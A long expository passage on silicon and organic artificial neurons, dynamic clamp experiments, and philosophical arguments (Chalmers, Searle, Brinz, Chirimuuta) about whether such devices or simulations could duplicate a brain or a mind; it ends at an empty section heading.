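Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, set out to match silicon neurons to two types of rat cell: a respiratory neuron from the brainstem and a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Using slices of brain kept alive, they injected 60 different ten-second current patterns into each neuron and recorded its voltage. The patterns combined steps in current, which reveal how quickly the various ion channels respond, with chaotic oscillations, which make the cell's state depend less on its earlier history.

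A recording of a neuron's membrane voltage doesn't show the state of its ion channels. Abu-Hassan and colleagues inferred this by data assimilation, a method that adjusts a model's unmeasured quantities until the model matches a series of measurements. They used the equations of their own circuit as the model, whereas earlier groups had fitted the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and transferred the results to hardware that obeyed slightly different equations.

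Their program searched for the settings that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2N) Σ [(V_i − x_i)² + u_i²]

Here V_i is the recorded voltage at moment i, x_i is the model's voltage, and N is the number of moments. u_i is the strength of an artificial pull towards the recording. Early in the search, this pull stops small errors from growing until the model's voltage no longer follows the cell's. The pull adds to the total, so the program also tries to reduce it, and a good fit has almost none left. For the hippocampal neuron, the fit covered 940 milliseconds in steps of 0.02 milliseconds, or 47,000 moments. The experimenters then removed the pull and used the equations to predict the cell's response to other currents.

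Like the 1991 neuron, the circuit scales up the cell's voltages, here by a factor of 12.4, to a range of 0 to 1.8 volts. On this scale, a transistor responds like a channel with a gating charge of about 8.7. To imitate a less sensitive channel, the designers add the currents of several transistor pairs whose thresholds are spread out. Nine pairs closely reproduced the measured activation curve of one potassium channel.

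### A good voltage match with many wrong spikes

Abu-Hassan and colleagues report 94 to 97 percent agreement between the predicted voltage and the cell's voltage across the 60 patterns. They also measured spike coincidence, which is 100 percent if all the spikes line up and zero if they line up no better than chance. The table gives the results they quote for individual tests, including one whose target was a computed Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

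| Target | Voltage match | Spike coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 96.4% | 97% and 91% |
| Respiratory neuron | 95% and 94% | 71% and 56% |
| Hippocampal neuron | 94% and 95.5% | 29% and 43% |

The voltage match is 100 percent minus the root-mean-square error, expressed as a percentage of the full voltage range. This measure is lenient because spikes are so short. Suppose a cell fires 20 times per second and each spike is a triangle 100 mV high and 1 millisecond wide. A model that reproduced the voltage between spikes perfectly but never fired would still score about 94 percent. Spike coincidence matters more for an implant that has to send signals to other neurons, and it was poor for the hippocampal cell.

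Some of the mismatch comes from the living neuron itself. Random fluctuations shift its spikes, so it responds differently when given the same current step twice. The computed neuron has no such fluctuations, which may help explain why its spikes were much easier to predict. But the model's errors for the respiratory neuron were largest when the test currents pushed the voltage lower than it had gone in the fitted stretch.

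Abu-Hassan and colleagues describe silicon devices with six types of channel, but they predicted the rat neurons' behavior by integrating the circuit's equations in Python. Their chip measurements come from a simpler neuron with only sodium, potassium and leak channels. They tested how well the equations describe that chip by trying to recover its settings from its voltage alone. The best-determined settings came out within 4 percent of the true values, while one that controls how fast the sodium current shuts off came out more than three times too high. Even so, the recovered settings predicted the chip's voltage well. A numerical simulation of the six-channel circuit therefore matched the living cells, and the simpler chip matched its own simulation. A six-channel chip would probably resemble the cells about as closely, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

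### Synapses that respond to dopamine

Abu-Hassan and colleagues' circuit reproduces only electrical behaviour. *Bio‐Plausible Multimodal Learning with Emerging Neuromorphic Devices* describes a device, built by Keene and colleagues in 2020, that also responds to a chemical signal. Living PC-12 cells, a laboratory cell line that releases dopamine, act as the sending side of a synapse, and a transistor made of a conducting polymer acts as the receiving side. Dopamine from the cells loses electrons at the transistor's gate electrode, and this reaction lastingly changes how well the transistor conducts. The amount of dopamine therefore affects the weight of the artificial synapse.

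In the brain, cells take transmitters back up after releasing them. Keene and colleagues imitated this with a stream of fluid. Dopamine collected and changed the synapse when the fluid flowed slowly, but a faster flow washed the dopamine away and the synapse recovered. *An organic brain-inspired platform with neurotransmitter closed-loop control, actuation and reinforcement learning* describes a similar polymer device that dopamine strengthens and hydrogen peroxide weakens.

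Other organic devices connect to cells electrically. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* describes how Juzekaeva and colleagues linked two unconnected neurons in a slice of rat cortex through a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. At first, spikes in one neuron raised the voltage of the other only slightly. Repeated stimulation lowered the memristor's resistance, and once it had roughly halved, the second neuron fired reliably.

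Memristors generally need more than 0.5 volts to work, whereas biological signals stay below 0.1 volts, according to *Memristors with Biomaterials for Biorealistic Neuromorphic Applications*. One way to lower the voltage is to add protein nanowires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, which make it easier for silver ions in the device to turn into metal. *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* presents an artificial neuron that uses this method and works at the voltage of an action potential. A University of Massachusetts Amherst group announced a successor in 2025, which it said also works at biological voltages. Matching a cell's voltage makes a device easier to connect to the cell, but the device still works by a different mechanism, since its proteins help to deposit silver rather than opening to let ions through as proteins in a cell membrane do.

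### The dynamic clamp: a calculation that drives a living cell

Since the early 1990s, physiologists have also connected living neurons to ordinary computers. In a dynamic clamp, an electrode measures the cell's voltage, a computer calculates the current that a missing ion channel would pass at that voltage, and an amplifier injects this current into the cell. The current changes the voltage, and the cycle repeats.

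*The background sodium leak channel NALCN is a major controlling factor* describes a simple case, in which experimenters added a leak to pituitary cells. The computer used the equation I = g(V − E), with the reversal potential E set to zero. If the conductance g is 0.2 nanosiemens and the cell's voltage V is −60 mV, the current I is −12 picoamps. The minus sign means that positive charge flows inward, so the amplifier injects 12 picoamps. If the voltage rises to −50 mV, the amplifier injects only 10 picoamps, so the current changes with the voltage as it would through real channels.

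The method also works for the channels that produce spikes. In experiments reported in *Sodium channels implement a molecular leaky integrator that detects action potentials*, physiologists blocked a neuron's own sodium channels with tetrodotoxin. A computer solved equations for the blocked channels 50,000 times per second and supplied their current. The rest of the neuron responded to this computed current, which the cell's proteins normally provide.

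The computer can also replace a whole neuron. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* describes pairs in which a living neuron and a simulated one inhibited each other. Whenever either one fired, the computer calculated the synaptic effect on the other, updating every 100 microseconds.

These experiments refute the claim that only physical emulations have real effects. A calculated sodium current has no effect on a cell until an amplifier delivers it through an electrode, but an analog neuron whose voltage ranges over 1.8 volts needs an amplifier too. If both systems deliver the same current, it has the same effect on the cell. The remaining difference is that the analog neuron's feedback loop consists of real voltages and currents, whereas the computer produces a matching current only at its output.

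A dynamic clamp also shares one of the silicon neuron's limitations. A calcium current calculated by the clamp would raise the cell's voltage without bringing in any calcium, so it would not trigger the chemical reactions that calcium sets off.

A simulation connected to a living cell, unlike one running alone, must finish each calculation before the cell's voltage has changed much. An analog circuit has no updates to finish, but it must run at biological speed, so a BrainScaleS-2 neuron would be far too fast to connect to a living cell. The analog circuit's practical advantage for implants is its low power. Abu-Hassan and colleagues' respiratory neuron used an average of 139 nanowatts, while the sodium-channel experiment needed a workstation with two eight-core processors.

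Electrodes are another obstacle. Samu, Marra and colleagues (2012) explain in *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC* that the injected current creates a false voltage on the electrode that delivers it, so experimenters have typically used a second electrode to measure the voltage. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* notes that this kind of connection has been possible with only one or a few living neurons at a time.

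### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what would happen if such replacements continued until no neurons were left. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, under which two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same kind of conscious experience. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, regardless of what they are made of.

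He starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon system called Robot has the same organisation as a person's brain but experiences nothing. He then imagines replacing one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Small converters at the chip's edges turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals. When a neighbouring neuron is replaced too, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the converters between them can be removed. Repeating this process eventually produces Robot. The organisation and everything the person says and does stay the same at every stage.

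Since the person is conscious and Robot is not, experience must disappear somewhere between them. If it disappears all at once, swapping a single chip in and out would turn rich experience off and on. Chalmers finds this implausible because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

The other possibility is that experience fades. Somewhere in the middle would be a person Chalmers calls Joe, who watches a basketball game and praises the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a dull pink. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out. People with certain brain injuries deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely doesn't fade, which means that Robot is conscious.

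This leaves open whether Robot's experiences are of the same kind as the person's. Perhaps Robot sees blue where the person sees red. In that case, if the replacement has ten equal stages, at least one stage must change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue. Suppose a surgeon installs that stage's silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience alternate between the two colours. But the person would never notice, because the organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers considers this even less plausible than fading.

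Searle had described a similar replacement with a different outcome. The patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons behave just as they did before and the chips do only what the neurons they replaced would have done.

Chalmers says this is an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can accept Joe as a strange but possible case. The argument also gives no special status to physical emulation. Chalmers's chips calculate, and he extends the argument to a single person who keeps track of every neuron on paper, provided the causal organisation survives. If he is right, an analog brain and a digital one with the same organisation would both be conscious.

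### Whether a chip could do a neuron's whole job

The argument assumes that a chip can reproduce every effect of a neuron that matters to the rest of the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta rejects this assumption. In a 2024 passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, she writes that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate". Such a device would be very different from the electronic substitutes that Chalmers imagines.

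Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that spikes work together with chemical signals, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular molecules. Each neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce their interactions without reproducing the chemistry. Learning also alters the physical structure of the tissue. A replacement would therefore have to sense and release the right substances, and change its structure and connections as a cell does. She says that all neuromorphic designs rely on a model of the brain that omits chemical signalling and treats neural processing as electrical impulses. Keene and colleagues' synapse is a partial exception because dopamine changes it, but the living cells supply the dopamine.

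She also argues that evolution made such dependence likely. A forearm that signals only by being up or down carries one bit. Its angle can signal many more values, but that code suits arms and is hard to transfer to another object. Brains use a lot of energy, so Chirimuuta expects evolution to have used every physical property of cells that could carry a signal efficiently. Imitating all of this in another material would then take far more resources than the original. This is a good reason to expect many details to matter, but it doesn't show which ones thought or experience requires, because a property can save energy without being necessary for what the brain does.

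Her claim is about what is feasible with resources that people could reasonably have. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on organisation and not on material, can accept it and keep their principle. Chalmers had anticipated the objection and replied that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has a brain's organisation, so the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can support a conscious system. But functionalists who reply this way can't use the principle alone to argue that any particular chip could be conscious.

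A bolder reply is that the imitation only needs more detail. In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) lists things that simple artificial neurons omit, including the effect of the brain's electric field on its own cells. Mitchell Porter, commenting on the essay, answers that such processes require a more detailed simulation but do not refute the view that the mind is a computation. Parra doubts that this can work in practice, because a simulation of every physical interaction could take longer than the age of the universe. Chirimuuta herself says that how much detail is enough is an open question in neuroscience, and cites a highly simplified model of cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

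Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2023), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, imagine implants that learn to do the work of damaged tissue in many patients. Engineers could eventually assemble the trained implants into a complete artificial brain. They expect flexible carbon-based materials to resemble neurons closely enough to remove any objection in principle, but admit that nobody could observe from outside whether such a brain feels anything.

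Present devices are far from that. Abu-Hassan and colleagues modelled only the cell body, omitting the dendrites and the calcium channels concentrated there. They also blocked synapses from other neurons with drugs during the recordings, so their test excluded signals that a replacement would have to handle. The memristor that joined two cortical neurons carried current between them, but according to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, such devices still lack key synaptic behaviours. A chip with these shortcomings would change the brain's organisation at the first replacement, whether it was analog or digital, so Chalmers's argument would not apply to it.

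## The simulated fire and the artificial heart: when a reproduction is a duplicate

When a chip replaces one neuron, the behaviour of the living neurons around it would show whether it does the neuron's job. An artificial brain built from scratch has no living neurons around it, so its builders would need another way to tell whether it had a mind or only imitated one. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program could never be enough by itself to produce a mind. His target was "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states.

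### Searle's room, water pipes and fire

Searle imagines himself in a locked room with stacks of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. To the people outside, his replies look like a native speaker's answers to questions about a story, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. Some critics replied that the room as a whole understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese.

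In another reply, which is closer to neuromorphic engineering, the program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a network of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse, and a man opens and closes the valves as the program directs. The pipes reproduce the brain's pattern of firings, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states.

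Searle adds that no one makes this mistake about other computer simulations. No one expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to soak anybody or a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. These examples don't settle the matter, because a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like fire or addition, so his case rests mainly on the Chinese room.

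Searle held that a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not claim that only living tissue could have them. He thought other kinds of chemistry might supply them, and compared this to whether anything other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only experiments can answer. Some critics predicted that engineers would eventually build devices with the right causal processes, whatever those are. Searle's only objection was that this was no longer a claim about programs.

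An analog silicon neuron doesn't run a program to produce its voltage, so the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to it. But Searle never identified the causal powers that produce understanding, so he gave no reason to think a silicon neuron has them.

### Matches, candles and a laptop

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz tries to turn Searle's phrase into a usable test. If a duplicate needed all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain, only an exact copy would do, including that person's memories and emotions, which aren't needed to understand Chinese. Requiring a duplicate to belong to the natural kind "brain" would also be too strict, since a total artificial heart duplicates a heart without belonging to the natural kind "heart". Brinz therefore requires only the causal powers relevant to the phenomenon in question, and he uses scientific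 models to identify them.

In his account, a model consists of a mathematical structure and a two-part interpretation. One part links the variables and parameters to measurable properties, and the other links the rules of change to causal processes. The equations of a planet's orbit can also describe an electron near an atomic nucleus if the variables stand for the electron's position and electrical attraction replaces gravity. Two models can also describe the same properties but different causal processes. Newtonian physics and general relativity give nearly the same equations for a planet's position, but the first explains the motion by a force and the second by the curvature of space.

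Brinz's main example is a model of forest fires that Drossel and Schwabl published in 1992. It divides a forest into cells, with 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree and 2 for a burning tree. At each step, a 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2, every 2 becomes a 0, and everything else stays the same. A single row of five cells might develop like this:

1 1 2 0 1 → 1 2 0 0 1 → 2 0 0 0 1 → 0 0 0 0 1

The fire spreads to the left and burns out, and the gap in the fourth cell keeps it from reaching the last tree. The numbers model a forest only when someone interprets them as trees and the rules as the spread of heat. With a different interpretation, they could model an infectious disease.

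A laptop can run this forest-fire model with two tiny capacitors for each cell. In Brinz's simplified description, both capacitors are empty for bare ground, only the second is charged for an unburned tree, and only the first is charged for a burning tree. The charges follow the pattern of the fire, but nothing burns. Now suppose students put candles on a chessboard, light those next to a burning candle and remove the ones that have burned. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads because the students follow the rules. If the students instead use matches and place them close together, each burning match lights its neighbours and the fire spreads by itself.

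The laptop and the candles simulate the forest fire, and the matches duplicate it. Brinz's definitions make the difference precise. A system simulates a target, relative to a model, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. It duplicates the target, relative to that model, if it meets three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties correspond one to one with the model's mathematical states, and the correspondence preserves their structure.
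2. They are the properties that the model's variables stand for.
3. They change through the causal processes that the model's rules describe.

The laptop meets neither the second condition nor the third, and the candles meet the second but not the third. The matches meet all three, even though a chessboard has no soil, wind or wildlife, because the model has none either. A metal and ceramic artificial heart likewise duplicates a human heart only relative to a model of fluid flow. Researchers have also printed hearts from human cells. These can't do a heart's work, but they duplicate a human heart relative to models of its anatomy and of the body's immune response. The two kinds of heart have little in common, which Brinz takes as evidence that duplication is always relative to a model.

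Under his definitions, whether a circuit duplicates a membrane or only simulates it can also depend on how a single equation is interpreted. A capacitor with a leak resistor follows the same equation as a passive membrane. The circuit duplicates the membrane if the model describes only charge leaking away in proportion to the voltage, but merely simulates it if the model also describes ions carrying that charge through proteins.

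### Six criteria for a brain

To find out what a duplicate of a brain would need, Brinz uses a model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman from 2008. It represents the cortex and thalamus of a mammal with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. Each neuron has two equations, the first of which is

C dv/dt = k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) − u + I

where C is the membrane's capacitance, v its voltage, u the combined effect of the voltage-dependent currents and I the input from synapses. The constants k, v_r and v_t shape the response to voltage. Each synapse has four more equations, so the whole model has over two billion. They include the concentration of dopamine, d, and the activity of an enzyme involved in learning, c. The strength of a synapse changes at a rate of c times d.

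Izhikevich and Edelman ran this model on a cluster of 60 processors, which counts as a simulation. From the interpretation of the equations, Brinz derives six requirements for a duplicate:

1. It has vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons, namely the right capacitance, voltage and current, and vast numbers with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
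3. Ion transport drives their behaviour.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change their strength over both short and long periods.
6. The connections between all these parts are appropriate.

Brinz thinks existing technology meets each of these requirements separately, with the possible exception of the last, but that no machine comes close to meeting all of them. For the first, he cites the ten million hardware "neurons" of SpiNNaker2, the successor to the digital machine SpiNNaker. This example is questionable because these "neurons" are parts of a digital processor system, which has no actual membrane voltages. For ion transport, he cites a device that computes with differences in ion concentration, and for dopamine, the synapse with living cells that Keene and colleagues built.

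The ion requirement matters most for silicon, but its basis is weaker than the list suggests. The neuron's equation has no term for ions. Izhikevich and Edelman deliberately avoided proposing specific causal processes, so Brinz takes the process from the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Izhikevich's equations simplify. In that model, sodium and potassium ions carry the currents. If the interpretation required only charge and voltage-dependent conductances, a silicon neuron could meet it. Ions belong in the interpretation of a biological neuron because they carry its currents, but this doesn't show that a mind needs them.

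The dopamine requirement raises the same difficulty. In the model, dopamine decays exponentially between releases, as the voltage does on a leaking capacitor. An engineer could build a circuit that follows this equation, but Brinz would count it as a simulation because the variable stands for dopamine concentration. He offers the model only as an example and doesn't claim it is the right one for minds.

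### A lower standard for computations

Many cognitive abilities may depend only on what the brain computes, not on its biology. Brinz therefore adapts his definition to computations, which he regards as medium-independent. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers usually represent 1 and 0 by high and low voltages, but they can also use opposite directions of magnetisation. A magnetic AND gate duplicates an electronic one relative to the model of an AND gate, though not relative to a model of electric currents.

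A duplicate of a computation can therefore use any physical quantities, but it must have a measurable one for each variable and parameter that changes in proportion to its value. The duplicate's parts must also interact as the model describes. A machine that reads and writes symbols on one tape can compute everything a two-tape machine can, but Brinz denies that it duplicates the two-tape machine, because it has only one tape.

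For neural computation, he uses the standard artificial neural network, in which neuron j has the activation

a_j = φ(Σ w_ji x_i)

Here x_i is the activation of input i, w_ji is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and φ is a function that turns the weighted sum into an output. A duplicate needs a physical quantity for every activation and every weight. In one teaching model built from wooden levers, strings and pulleys, the displacements of the levers are the activations and the positions of the pulleys are the weights.

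Memristors can do the same job electrically. The current through a memristor equals the voltage across it times its conductance. With 0.2 volts across a conductance of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 3 microamps. A wire that joins the two carries their sum, 5 microamps. The voltages are the inputs and the conductances are the weights, so doubling a weight means doubling a conductance.

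A digital computer has no such proportions. It usually stores each activation and weight in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If a charged capacitor stands for each bit set to one, doubling a weight from 1 to 2 in this format reduces the number of charged capacitors from seven to one.

Brinz's two standards apply to Neurogrid, the Heidelberg chip, the 1991 neuron and a digital simulation, though he doesn't discuss Neurogrid and mentions the Heidelberg chip only in a footnote.

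| Standard | Requirement | 1991 neuron | Neurogrid | BrainScaleS-2 | Digital simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Many parts with the properties of neurons and synapses | One neuron | Neurons, but shared synapses | Yes, electrically, but few per chip | No |
| Brain | Spiking voltages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brain | Ion transport | No | No | No | No |
| Brain | Dopamine and enzymes | No | No | No | No |
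| Brain | Changing synapses | Not in the basic circuit | Not individually | Yes, with a processor's help | Calculated |
| Brain | Appropriate connections | Single cell | Partly, through address tables | Partly, through digital packets | Stored as data |
| Computation | A proportional quantity for each activation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation | A proportional quantity for each weight | No network | No, because synapses are shared | No, because weights are stored as bits | No |

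The lack of ion transport is enough to rule out all four as duplicates of a brain, and it would rule out any other circuit in which only electrons carry the current. By the lower standard, the 1991 neuron could duplicate a model of what a single cell computes, but it is not a network. Neurogrid has physical activations, but it cannot duplicate a model that gives each connection its own weight.

BrainScaleS-2 comes closer because every connection has its own circuit. But the charges that store a connection's six-bit weight don't rise and fall with the weight. Increasing the weight from 31 to 32, or about 3 percent, flips every bit, from 011111 to 100000.

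A defender of the chip could point out that whenever a spike arrives, a synapse turns its stored weight into a current pulse of proportional height. An experimenter could measure that height at any time by sending in a spike, much as they could measure a memristor's resistance by sending a current through it. This reply is reasonable and makes the verdict on BrainScaleS-2 less certain than the verdict on a digital simulation. But the pulse lasts only a few nanoseconds, and learning on the chip changes the weight by rewriting its bits. A chip with analog neurons and memristors as synapses avoids the problem, and Brinz considers such chips candidates for duplicating small neural networks.

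### Choosing the model

Brinz argues that duplication can be relative to a model even if nobody writes the model down first. On this view, a bored student who plays with matches on a chessboard duplicates the forest fire as well as a diligent student does, because the same model is true of both fires.

He also considers the objection that if a forest fire in Germany duplicates one in Portugal, under a model that ignores railways and architecture, then Germany might seem to duplicate Portugal. He answers that a model represents something only if people can use it to draw conclusions about that thing, and the forest-fire model doesn't support any conclusions about countries.

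Real systems also contain noise, so none matches a model perfectly. Brinz allows a margin of error, which depends on how accurate the model needs to be. An analog neuron with slightly irregular spikes could therefore duplicate a cell relative to a model of firing rates, but not relative to one that predicts individual spikes.

Minds pose a harder problem. A surgeon who needs a working pump has good reason to judge an artificial heart by a model of fluid flow. But if a machine is conscious, it is conscious no matter which model a scientist uses to describe it. Searle insisted that whether something has a mind can't depend on the beholder. Brinz could answer that the relevant model is the one that correctly identifies what consciousness depends on. That would remove the choice of model, but no one has such a model. His account clarifies the disagreement over whether a chip duplicates a mind,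 but it can't resolve it.

### Numbers and virtual objects in a computer

A defender of digital simulation could argue that Brinz looks for the wrong kind of property in a computer. A gas has a temperature even though no single molecule in it does. In the same way, a group of 32 capacitors might have the higher-level property of representing 0.93, even though no single capacitor has that value.

Brinz accepts that higher-level properties can be real and measurable, but he objects that the order of bit patterns depends on a coding scheme. Under another scheme, the same charges would represent different numbers, and the pattern for the smaller number might represent the larger one. Hot and cold, by contrast, have an order that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales both preserve it.

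This reply works for bits that sit in memory, but it is less convincing for a running computer. The processor's adding circuits treat the patterns in a fixed way, and with a different code their operations would no longer be additions, so the coding scheme is partly built into the machine. But Brinz also argues that in an artificial neural network, activity passes directly from one neuron to its neighbours through their connections, whereas in a computer's memory, the capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones. The processor reads one value and writes another, whichever neurons they belong to.

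A simulation might also contain virtual neurons with virtual voltages, which an experimenter can read off the screen. Chalmers has defended the view that virtual objects really exist. Brinz points out that even on this view a virtual voltage is not a voltage, so virtual neurons can't meet the standard for a brain. They are harder to rule out under the lower standard, because it accepts any measurable property that changes in the right way.

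Brinz borrows an argument from the philosopher Claus Beisbart that a calculation doesn't determine what its virtual objects are. The program that models burning trees could equally model infected patients, so nothing in it makes the objects trees. This is a good argument against virtual trees, but it doesn't work well against virtual computation. A model of a computation doesn't specify what its variables stand for, so it makes no difference whether they are trees or patients. Brinz also relies on doubts about whether virtual events can cause anything, and that question seems more important.

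### Chalmers's reply about causal organisation

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, accepts that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane but denies that the same is true of minds. He calls the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts its "causal topology". Stretching the system can preserve this pattern, as can replacing a small part with another that does the same job, or a mechanical link with an electrical one. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology.

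Most properties depend on more than a system's causal topology, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its parts still interact as they did in the air. If metal parts gradually replaced those of a digestive system while preserving the causal pattern, the system would at some point stop breaking down food. A simulation can likewise have the same causal topology as a hurricane without any wind or air, or as a stomach without digesting food.

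Chalmers argues that mental properties are different because belief, learning and perception are defined by what they do, so any system with the same causal pattern has them too. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge. Conscious experience doesn't consist in doing something, so to show that it is also preserved, he relies on the thought experiment of switching back and forth between neurons and silicon. His reply to Searle is therefore stronger for belief and learning than for experience.

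In Brinz's terms, Chalmers holds that the correct model of a mind specifies no material. But they disagree about when a machine shares the brain's organisation. Chalmers describes that organisation by listing the parts, a finite number of states for each part, and rules for how the states change one another. He considers this enough because no biological system can realistically depend on infinite precision. If so, a digital machine with fine enough steps can have the same organisation as an analog one. The parts also have to correspond to separate regions of the machine, but separate memory locations seem to qualify if one value reliably changes another. Chalmers sets aside how the parts influence one another, so it needn't matter that the influence passes through a shared processor. Brinz treats this indirect route as a reason to deny that the computer duplicates the network.

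Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects Chalmers's view and compares thinking to heating. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but heating is a dynamical property, not a computational one. He holds that computation likewise can't implement the causal structure of cognition. The comparison makes his position clear but doesn't by itself show that thinking is more like heating than adding.

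Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that people who object to simulated minds often confuse failing to duplicate a brain with failing to realise its organisation. A computer simulation doesn't duplicate the brain, because it has a different physical constitution, but it might still realise the same organisation, meaning that it physically has that organisation and doesn't only represent it. If consciousness depends on organisation, only the second failure matters, and someone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say which part of the organisation is missing. Kanai and Ma stress that their conclusion is conditional. It doesn't imply that present computers are conscious, and it fails if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. Another challenge is integrated information theory, on which consciousness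 depends on the cause-and-effect structure of the physical hardware, so even a perfect functional simulation could lack it.

A position between Chalmers's and Searle's favours analog chips. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 challenges to digital consciousness and notes that someone can believe that computation produces consciousness and still deny it to digital machines, if the computation has to be analog. On that view, a silicon neuron could contribute to a mind, but a program that calculates the same voltages could not. The view requires some computations to depend on the physical quantities that carry them out.

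### Does computation depend on its medium?

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 for formal systems, which people can embody in any material with enough distinguishable states. Gualtiero Piccinini has since made it part of his definition of physical computation. Chirimuuta explains that Piccinini distinguishes it from the weaker idea that different mechanisms can do the same job. Mousetraps come in many designs, but each has to act on a mouse, which restricts its size and strength. A computation doesn't have to act on such an object, so it doesn't restrict the material in this way. Piccinini holds that neural computation is also medium-independent, citing the spikes that carry signals and the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system.

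Corey Maley argues that analog computation is an exception. An analog computer represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that varies with it, and its designers use its physical properties to do the calculation. In one old device for finding integrals, a small wheel rests on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel is from the disc's centre, the faster it turns, so its total rotation gives the integral of that distance over time. Explaining how the device calculates therefore requires describing the rotation and the distance.

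Brinz calls computations medium-independent, yet his lower standard requires physical quantities to change in proportion to the variables. Haugeland's definition has no such requirement, and 32 bits have more than enough distinguishable states to represent a weight. Under that definition, a neural network on a laptop could count as a duplicate of the computation, unless the network's structure ruled it out. Requiring proportionality makes more sense if neural computation is analog in Maley's sense, but then it isn't fully medium-independent.

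Zoe Drayson defends medium independence against such arguments. She agrees that the electrical properties of nerve tissue affect how the brain processes information. But in her view, to compute is to implement a formal system, and no formal system depends on a particular material. Chirimuuta replies that engineers built digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains didn't evolve for that purpose. Neuroscientists can model the brain computationally by leaving out most of its details, but this doesn't show that those details are irrelevant to what the brain does.

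She proposes a more practical test. A system's abilities are practically medium-independent if a formal description of the system accounts for all the abilities researchers have observed, and if people could implement that description in a fundamentally different material with resources they could reasonably obtain. Digital computers pass, and so do most analog ones, since a rigid plastic disc would integrate as well as a metal one. Her claim therefore differs from Maley's, because a calculation can require rotation without requiring metal.

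Chirimuuta expects the brain to fail this test. Existing neural network models reproduce only some of the brain's abilities, and she thinks a description that included all the relevant chemistry would be too large to run. She also argues that keeping a code separate from its material takes extra resources. Morse code is separate in this way because only the length of each flash or sound matters. Computers achieve a similar separation by holding everything else steady, for example with fans that stop heat from disturbing the voltages. She sees no reason for evolution to have put resources into such a separation, so she infers that the brain's chemistry and metabolism are not separate from thought.

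If she is right, a silicon neuron that meets Brinz's lower standard would duplicate only a simplified model of what a neuron does. But her conclusion depends on the resources a sufficiently detailed imitation would need, which she doesn't calculate. She suggests that researchers estimate the computing power needed to simulate both the electrical and chemical signals in a single neural circuit. That estimate would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a physical limit, and whether analog machines, which may need less energy than digital ones, could come closer to overcoming it.

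## The wall that runs a word processor: does an analog neuron need an interpreter?

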